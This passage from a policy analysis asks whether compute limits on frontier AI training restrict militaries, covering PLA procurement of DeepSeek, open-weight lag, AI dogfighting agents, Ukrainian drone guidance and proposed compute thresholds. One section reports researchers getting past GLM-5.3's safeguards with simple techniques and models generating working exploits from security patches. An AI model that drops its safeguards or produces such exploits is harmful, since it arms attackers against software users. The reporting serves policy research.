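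A notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether anyone delivered the system, whether it worked, or whether soldiers use it. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say that public notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The most secret purchases presumably never appear in public. The collections may also overlap. The committees describe a cyber-range notice of 10 July that calls for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui notice uses the same two phrases, so both may belong to one project.

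The notices do show how quickly units became interested. The one from Anhui came about two months after DeepSeek released R1.

### What sixteen chips can do

The request for sixteen H100s is the most informative because it allows a rough estimate of what the laboratory could do with them. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s, so sixteen are far more than one copy needs. Running at full speed for a week, the sixteen chips would perform about 10^22 operations, roughly seven times the upper bound for EdgeRunner 20B's final training run. At that speed, a pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP would take about twenty years.

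So the laboratory could easily have fine-tuned either model but could not have built a strong one from scratch. It may not have started from a purely Chinese model. "DeepSeek-70B" probably means DeepSeek's best-known model of that size, which was Meta's Llama 3.3 fine-tuned on R1's answers.

Two other requests for hardware mention no language model. In July 2025, a unit requested a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". A year earlier, another unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

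### CSET's argument for slowing the labs

McFaul and Bresnick use the notices to defend export controls. As far as they know, commercial labs rather than the state build China's most capable models, and the PLA deploys those labs' models. They conclude that restricting the labs' computing power will "ultimately also hamper" the PLA.

This is the best current defence of the claim that limiting frontier pretraining caps what militaries can build, because it concerns a real military and a limit already in force. The argument holds even if adaptation adds a good deal, as long as the PLA's own adaptation doesn't make up for whatever the labs lose.

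The claim about who builds the models looks sound. According to *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为芯片 推动国产AI算力部署* (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is ten thousand times as many chips as the PLA laboratory wanted. A secret state project on that scale would have to compete with the labs for scarce hardware. State institutions do get some restricted chips, and Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports one such case, but that access falls far short of what a frontier training run requires.

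There is good evidence that the PLA is interested in commercial models, but little that it uses them. The interest fits a wider habit of buying from civilian firms, which *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines in detail. PLA units have also sought DJI drones and Unitree's robot dogs. The one procurement notice that gives model sizes specifies 32 and 70 billion parameters, far below the largest open models. A slowdown at the frontier would affect units that choose models of this size only after a delay. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

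It is harder to tell whether controls slow the labs. China has much less computing power than the United States, a gap that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called "substantial" and largely a result of the controls, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

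That is a ratio of about seven to one. Training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so if a country's best model tracked its computing power, China's would be about 17 months behind. The measured lags are much shorter. The calculation is crude, because a country's total computing power also covers inference and a lab can concentrate its share on one big run. Chinese firms also rent Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia, a route that Washington moved to close in November. Distillation and published methods probably account for some of the remaining difference.

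This evidence doesn't prove that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how strong Chinese models would be without them. DeepSeek's position suggests the controls have some effect. It still trains mainly on Nvidia chips, has no plan to train on the 160,000 chips it has ordered from Huawei, and would buy more of Huawei's best chips if it could get them. The existing order alone may take over a year to fill. But the delivery company Meituan disclosed in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

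### Nvidia's reply

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware in the notices between 2023 and 2026, which contradicts part of his claim. The congressional commission also says that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's best chips because Huawei's and Cambricon's still trail them, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

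Huang has a point, though, that the PLA may want American chips without needing them. Many of the notices require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips. A unit that only wants to run a downloaded model can manage with slower Chinese hardware, since running a model places fewer demands on chips and software than training one. DeepSeek itself is about to run models on Chinese hardware on a vast scale.

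Even if Huang were entirely right about the PLA's own computers, CSET's main argument would still hold, because the PLA can run DeepSeek on Huawei chips and still depend on the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used for training. In January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek improve models that the PLA later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia gave a commercial reason for such work, quoted in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), that it promotes the company's "ecosystem flywheel" and improves its products, but this doesn't address the military use.

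### How far behind open models are

The PLA wants many of these models for networks without internet access, so it needs models it can store and run itself. Open-weight models meet that need, and any other military can download the same files. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models is therefore a fair measure of how far behind the frontier every military's starting model is, at minimum.

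Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index. For each open model, he found when a proprietary model had first scored as well and gave the lag in days. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

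Epoch AI also measured the lag in cybersecurity alone, using a cyber version of its capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model in October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Published estimates of the lag vary widely.

| Published | What the tests covered | Lag of open models | Source |
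|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General ability | 93 days | Raschka |

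Raschka's figure and Barry's differ partly because of timing. Epoch AI published its cyber comparison a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro launched. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At launch, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of Kimi's cyber lag, so the two figures describe different models as well as different skills.

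The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, some time after R1's release. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, deliberately or not, and open developers may do this more. Military tasks are more like the private tests, because few developers will have trained on them. Raschka's estimate of three months is therefore probably too short for an army that uses a model without modifying it.

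A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving:

lag = gap in ability / rate at which the frontier improves

Epoch AI estimates that the gap averaged 8 points on its index in the first months of 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was four months, which implies that the frontier was rising by roughly 24 points a year. At the longer-run rate of 16.6 points a year, the same gap would amount to a lag of nearly six months. The lag can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows, if the frontier speeds up enough. An army facing a stronger opponent cares about the gap in ability, so a shorter lag should not reassure it much.

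The House committees went further than any of these estimates, writing that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. They relied partly on an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete software exploits without human help. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

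That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, since models can trail by that much on average across many cyber tests and still gain one ability sooner. For a military that mainly wants exploits, that early ability may matter more than the average.

### What the delay is worth

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the dispute over restricting such systems irrelevant. He was right that the restriction could not last, but the defenders' results suggest that four months were long enough for it to be useful.

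Once the weights are public, a government that wants to use them faces few obstacles. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the House committees say that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions whose users had not yet received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000, which a small country with no AI industry could afford.

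For the PLA, open release also weakens the last step of CSET's argument. If export controls stopped every Chinese lab tomorrow, the PLA could keep the Chinese models it has and later move to foreign open ones. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so the immediate loss would be under three months of progress. The PLA might distrust an American model, and some of its units would lose support from domestic suppliers. But if DeepSeek-70B was the version built on Llama, at least one PLA laboratory was willing to use a model derived from an American one.

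The PLA would lose more if American developers also stopped publishing strong weights. It would have only ageing models and whatever improvements it could make itself, while closed American models moved ahead. The effect of limiting Chinese labs therefore depends heavily on what developers elsewhere publish. Other countries' militaries are also exposed to China's decisions about access. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. If it did, those militaries would have to use older or weaker starting models, while the PLA could keep buying the best Chinese ones.

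If a limit instead bound only the leading American labs, open developers at their recent pace would match today's best public models in roughly three to seven months, or later on tasks that resemble the private benchmarks. They might take longer without newer American models to distil. Once they caught up, the limit would no longer hold back anyone who could download a model, because further progress would depend on the unrestricted developers.

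These months measure the gap between models, but armies fight with fielded systems. A military could easily lose a 93-day lead while it waits for permission to install the better model. CSET's *Reports* includes one on the US government's security approval process, which it describes as a major barrier to getting technology to troops quickly. The PLA may be faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 and drew attention to the PLA's prototyping and rapid acquisition timelines.

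Adapting a model for one task can also cancel the delay. EdgeRunner 20B matched GPT-5 at recalling doctrine within about two months of GPT-5's release, although it started from a much weaker model. This doesn't work for every task or starting model. OpenAI, for example, tried to make gpt-oss strong at hacking and failed.

GLM-5.3 is a harder case for defenders of pretraining limits because it improved at hacking. CAISI had judged its predecessor, GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Zhipu then built GLM-5.3 on the same base. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that "every gain comes from post-training". Few armies could match Zhipu's staff and practice tasks, but they did not need to because Zhipu published the result. A freeze on pretraining in July 2026 would not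 have prevented this improvement.

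## Drones, dogfighting software and other systems that need no frontier model

GLM-5.3 improved without new pretraining, but it relied on an existing pretrained base model. Much military software doesn't need one. Small training runs can produce software that flies a fighter in a dogfight, or steers a drone towards a tank after the drone loses its radio link. These systems test the broadest version of the cap claim, that controlling the largest training runs limits what militaries can build at all.

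### A dogfighting contest

In 2019 and 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams write software to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena, largely from open-source parts. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a two-degree cone ahead of its nose, from 500 to 3,000 feet away. Damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. A pilot or program that dropped below 1,000 feet in altitude lost, and five minutes without a kill was a draw.

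Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, won the final in August 2020. Aviation Today (2020) reported that its agent then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, in all five rounds. Heron had trained the agent with reinforcement learning alone. According to Futurism, the company said the training took more than 4 billion simulations, or about 12 years of flight time. Twelve years is about 380 million seconds, so the 4 billion probably counts single decisions, at roughly ten a second, rather than whole fights.

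Lockheed Martin came second and published much more detail. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent made of three small networks and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One network manoeuvred for a safe position behind the opponent, and the other two went for shots, one more aggressively. This agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0.

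Each of the three networks had one hidden layer of 12,288 neurons. If a network takes in about 50 numbers describing the two aircraft, it has roughly 700,000 parameters, a thirty-thousandth as many as EdgeRunner 20B. Each network took up to a month to train on a rented machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips, and the selector took up to a week. If every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would be about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, under a thousandth of a 10^25 limit. The real figure was probably far lower, because the machine's CPUs could not simulate the flight physics fast enough to keep the V100s busy.

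The contest suited software because every agent received its opponent's exact position and speed, with no sensor noise. The organisers gave the human pilot a virtual-reality display meant to show the same information, but the pilot still had to read it. The agents were also brittle. Pope and colleagues found that rounding differences of about a millionth between two types of chip could turn a win into a loss, and they had to cut off the extra decimals.

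### From the simulator to real aircraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against simulated opponents on 12 flights in December 2022. In 2023 the X-62A flew against a real, crewed F-16, which was a first according to DARPA's *ACE*. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the aircraft passed within half a mile of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off. Officials did not disclose who won, so the flights are evidence that an AI agent can safely fly a real fighter in a dogfight, but not that it beats a human pilot.

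Later tests covered some of what the contest had left out. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights that April, in which agents used a real infrared sensor instead of perfect information. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with no change to the jet's core software. The programme's manager said "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in a real war and how far to trust them.

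The Swedish manufacturer Saab is more confident. It has flown its own agents on the Gripen E fighter for about two years, including in combat beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes such combat as the next step for the American programme. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Saab's head of advanced programmes considers the agents ready for operational use and says only the customer's ability to absorb them is delaying them. His view may reflect Saab's interest in selling them.

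Saab trained these agents mainly on ordinary processors, which controls on AI chips do not cover. It has only now moved to a shared Swedish cluster of 1,152 Nvidia GB300 chips to retrain agents faster. At full speed, that cluster could perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks, so inspectors looking for big clusters would notice it. But Saab says it had already trained deployable agents without the cluster.

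A lack of realistic training probably limits this work more than a lack of computing power. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* explains that developers train in simulators because real flight data is scarce, expensive and often classified, and that more of the training carries over when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons closely match the real ones. A larger training run can't make up for an air force's limited knowledge of its rival's missiles.

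### Guidance on a cheap chip

Ukraine uses narrow AI in combat. Its forces fly large numbers of small attack drones by remote control, and Russian jamming often breaks the link. On drones with onboard guidance, a small vision model follows the target and steers the last part of the flight, so the drone no longer needs a steady connection or a very skilled operator.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, so the models fit on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly as the enemy adapts. To save time, the companies start from open-source vision software. According to Breaking Defense's (2025) summary of the study, Ukraine retrained publicly available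 models on its own combat data. By October 2025, the head of one Ukrainian organisation said adding AI targeting to a drone cost as little as $25, according to War Room (2025).

So these drone models do start from a base model, but it is nowhere near frontier scale. Small vision models need on the order of 10^10 operations to process one image, and about three times that to train on it. Training for a hundred passes through 100,000 images would use about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which would take one A100 about 16 minutes at full speed. A run a million times larger would still be under a 10^25 FLOP limit.

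CSIS reports that onboard guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that a strike can now take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since those hit rates imply an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit before and fewer than 1.5 now. Software can now recognise a target from an average of about 1 kilometre away in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions, compared with 300 metres before.

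These figures come from people who build or use the drones, not from a controlled trial, and the military counts a strike as accurate if it lands within a "reasonable radius". Guided drones were also still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. But the gain would still be large if it were half the reported size.

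The same approach has since reached ground robots, which CSIS had described as largely unexplored. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) describes an autonomy module that its maker is preparing to mass-produce. The 30% figure comes from one combat unit's statistics, so it is weaker evidence than the drone results.

The vision models that Chinese military researchers have compressed are similar systems. The Academy of Military Sciences tested its target recogniser in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines, according to the Reuters review published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The National University of Defense Technology wanted its model to let a drone that had lost communications analyse live video and support targeting decisions. The review gives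 no hit rates for either model, and a simulation is weak evidence of how they would perform against jamming or decoys.

Governments could slow such work more by restricting parts than by restricting training runs. CSIS lists China's ban on selling key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine among the pressures that shaped the Ukrainian industry.

### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI policy has been guarding against the wrong military uses. It concentrates on whether general-purpose models might someday help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armies already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets, with deadly results for civilians. The paper's main examples are three Israeli systems that are not general-purpose models: Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They used personal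 data to make error-prone predictions in the war in Gaza.

A compute threshold would miss all of these systems. The US executive order then in force required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues note that almost no existing model reached the general threshold, so the rule effectively exempted the models that militaries were using. The rule also didn't apply to narrow models built for one military purpose, which can do that job better than general models. They also reject compute as a measure of danger, because developers had matched the performance of large models with much less compute.

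They would regulate data instead, above all by keeping personal information out of commercial models' training data. They also suggest separating military models from commercial ones.

The dogfighting agents and Ukraine's drones support the point about narrow models, but restricting personal data would not stop either of them. The agents learn in a simulator and don't need personal data. Ukraine has its own footage of the war and invites partners to train models on it, as its then defence minister said in May 2026 after meeting the head of the American software company Palantir, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Restrictions on personal data make more sense against a system like Lavender, although an army that runs its own surveillance might not need a commercial source.

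Khlaaf and colleagues also worry that commercial general-purpose models are moving into targeting, and cite a company that advertised software for writing targeting reports from public sources. This concern weakens the paper's argument against compute limits, because if armies come to depend on such models, limits on training better ones will start to affect them.

### What narrow systems leave out

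Defenders of pretraining limits can accept most of this criticism. Shavit, like Sastry and colleagues, had already conceded that controls on large training runs would not stop narrow military AI. They wanted those controls to limit general abilities, such as planning, writing software and doing research, which let one model take on thousands of tasks that nobody trained it for.

Lockheed's agent produces four numbers, for the throttle and three control surfaces, and can't read an order or judge whether a fight is worth having. Narrow systems like this need a separate simulator or dataset for each new job, and often frequent retraining. CSIS says target-recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. A general model can help engineers write the software for narrow systems, so a pretraining limit might indirectly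 slow their development a little.

This is a fair defence of pretraining limits, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that they limit what militaries can build at all. It also doesn't show that narrow systems are minor, since a weapon that hits about five times as often changes a battle even if its software can do nothing else.

The lack of general ability may start to matter for fully autonomous weapons. CSIS found no weapons in Ukraine that could pursue a goal by themselves in unpredictable conditions, mainly because AI was not good enough. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) stresses the difficulty of fitting that much capability into a 10-inch drone. A stronger frontier model would not help much unless someone could shrink it enough to run on the drone or keep the drone linked to a larger computer.

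### Language models above the narrow systems

Coordinating several narrow systems can itself be a narrow task. Lockheed's selector was smaller than the networks it chose between, and against every opponent the agent using it won at least as often as the best single network. A small network can learn this kind of coordination if a simulator can reproduce the situation and score the result.

Language models become useful when the information arrives in words. Ukraine increasingly requires drones and sensors to feed a shared real-time picture of the battlefield, and one of the connected tools extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. According to The Insider, Palantir's Gotham platform combines satellite, radar and other data and lets users direct sensors towards possible targets. A language model that could read all this information and instruct the drones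 would connect general-purpose AI with the narrow systems.

Saab's new training programme develops both reinforcement learning agents and large language models, and the company says it can combine them into hybrids that handle single tasks well and respond to wider events. PLA units have submitted purchase requests for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. Neither Saab's description nor the PLA's requests show that such systems work. DARPA is preparing for human pilots to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. According to CSIS's study, Ukrainian drone swarms had not advanced beyond small experiments.

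A hybrid would probably divide the work by speed. Lockheed's networks adjusted the controls fifty times a second, while gpt-oss-20b on a laptop writes 23 tokens a second, which is less than a short sentence of orders. The language model could set goals every few seconds or minutes while the small networks fly the aircraft.

A pretraining limit would affect only the language model in such a system. Current models would have real weaknesses in that role, since even the best one tested on MA-Bench missed much of what human planners expected. Post-training might reduce those weaknesses even if pretraining were frozen, and a military could download an open model a few months behind the best. An army that could not get a better language model would still have its drones and dogfighting agents, but people would keep doing more of the coordination than they would with a better model.

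## Rules that count computing done after pretraining

The language model in such a system would usually be one that the army had downloaded and trained further. A limit on pretraining alone doesn't count that extra training, so some lawmakers and researchers have proposed counting it too. Three texts from 2025 give numerical thresholds. None is mainly about armies, but each could help a pretraining limit still restrict what armies can build if its threshold covered the kind of adaptation they do.

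### A third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that built it. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies the model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of a legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the Act's highest risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

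The European Commission wanted those who modify a model to count as new providers only if the change is significant. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and should not face the full set of duties for a small change. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

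There is a good reason for using a share instead of a fixed number. The same documents take more compute to train into a larger model, but in a ratio the model's size cancels out:

share = new training tokens / original training tokens

For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is therefore 5 trillion new tokens. The US Army's 4,300 unclassified publications came to about 80 million tokens. The guidelines include no calculation or experiment to explain why the share should be a third.

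### Fifteen percent

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a lower share for the United States. The 2023 executive order on AI left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, in one run or several combined. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposal no longer has a rule to amend.

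They were looking for the smallest amount of extra training that would detectably improve a model. From DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022, they estimated that loss varies by about 1% through chance, so a fall of 2% would be a real improvement. They took loss to fall with compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula omits the fixed part of the loss in the Chinchilla law, which no amount of compute removes. The exponent applies only to the rest. For Chinchilla, the fixed part was about 1.69 of a total loss of roughly 1.94. Cutting that total by 2% would take about three times the compute, so the same method would put the line closer to 200% than 15%.

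The method also treats fine-tuning as if it were more pretraining. A search for a 2% fall in loss would have missed the jump from GPT-4o to o3, because pretraining loss almost didn't change.

Pistillo and Villalobos also had practical reasons for setting a high threshold. Like Heim and Koessler, they thought ordinary fine-tuning was too small and too common to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos also estimated that 15% of the computing in a 10^26-operation training run would cost over $15 million, which only large organisations could pay. A defence ministry could easily pay that but would seldom need to spend so much.

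### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes the strictest limits, in a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. A government would have to report any other run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

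The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 operations partly because sixteen H100 chips take about a week to perform that many, and the treaty would require anyone with a larger cluster to keep it in a monitored facility. Models trained at that scale had also seemed harmless so far. They call all their numbers best guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as an "available proxy".

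### A military fine-tune under all three

Suppose an army fine-tunes a 10^25 FLOP base model with another 10^21 FLOP, a little less than the upper bound for EdgeRunner 20B's final run. This adds 0.01% to the original compute, and one H100 could do it in twelve days at full speed. The added compute would have to be about 3,300 times larger to reach the EU's threshold, 1,500 times larger to reach 15% of the original compute, and 10 times larger to need approval under the MIRI draft.

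Heavier kinds of post-training get different results.

| Compute added to a 10^25 FLOP base | EU guidelines | 15% proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (fine-tuning on manuals) | No effect | Not counted | No approval needed |
| 2 × 10^23 (mid-training for a 70-billion-parameter model) | No effect | Not counted | Banned |
| 10^24 (RL on 1,000 A100s for five weeks) | No effect | Not counted | Banned |
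| 2 × 10^24 | No effect | Counted | Banned |
| 10^25 (as much as pretraining) | Modifier may become a provider | Counted | Banned |

The 15% proposal would have made little difference for this base model. Even if the army doubled the model's compute, the total would be 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's reporting threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the threshold would cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but such a model would need nearly six times its original compute in fine-tuning to reach it.

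The EU rule also doesn't stop anyone from training. A new provider must document the modification and summarise the data used for it. If the model is in the highest risk class, the provider must also assess and reduce risks. These duties apply only to someone who supplies the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

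Only the MIRI draft would restrict militaries much, because each government promises not to conduct banned runs itself. It would ban the mid-training and large-scale RL that gave reasoning models much of their strength. But the limits apply to each run, and the article that sets them has no rule for a series of runs on the same model. Sixteen H100s working at full speed for a year could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in weekly runs that each stay just under 10^22. That total is five times the limit on post-training, so inspectors would need a rule for adding runs together.

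Distillation would be harder to count. To decide whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission includes the compute used to generate private training data, even for answers that the developer throws away. It leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model or to generate public data. None of GPT-3.5's compute would therefore count toward a student model trained on the GPT-3.5 outputs that Notre Dame published. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however small the student. That would cover a student of a frontier model, provided the regulator knew which model was the teacher.

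### How a fixed threshold erodes

Even a threshold that caught the right models at first would gradually stop doing so. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls like this:

compute needed after *t* years = original compute / 6^*t*

A 10^25 threshold would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two to keep covering models as capable as those it covered at the start.

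The 2023 survey of tools and other enhancements put most gains at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the same rate of sixfold a year, those gains equal about 11 to 20 months of progress in efficiency (ln 5 / ln 6 = 0.90 years and ln 20 / ln 6 = 1.67 years). A third more pretraining compute equals only about two months, and 15% more equals about one. The percentage rules therefore apply only after a developer adds a large amount of compute, although methods that need little compute can improve ability on some tasks far more.

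Scher and colleagues use a slower rate of threefold a year, but still conclude that a limit on compute can't last without a limit on research. At their rate, a run small enough to need no approval could match a banned one of 10^24 after about four years, or two and a half years at sixfold. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of progress at their rate.

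They would therefore ban research that makes general models more capable, and restrict runs above 10^22 to methods on an approved list. They expect this to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people. They are particularly worried about more efficient ways of using fine-tuning or inference, because these could emerge with little warning. The ban would slow the discovery of better post-training methods, but armies could still use everything already published. Armies could also still improve their prompts and scaffolds largely without restriction, because the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's weights.

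Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan puts most of the year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, the executive order's old reporting threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models. He said that relying on it alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

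David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold. In October, he had made a similar complaint about a draft bill from Anthropic, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

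Sacks and McCandlish describe two effects of the same fixed threshold. More small companies cross it as chips get cheaper, while improving methods keep a growing number of dangerous models below it. A regulator can't fix both problems by moving the threshold, because raising it to spare start-ups would exempt more of the models that worry McCandlish.

Plan A, one of the monitoring plans that backslashN thinks are at risk of failing, would also let developers publish better algorithms. If unmonitored clusters become big enough to exploit those algorithms, publishing them would help whoever owns the clusters, including militaries.

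### Weights that anyone can download

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control finished models directly. Its export rule required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

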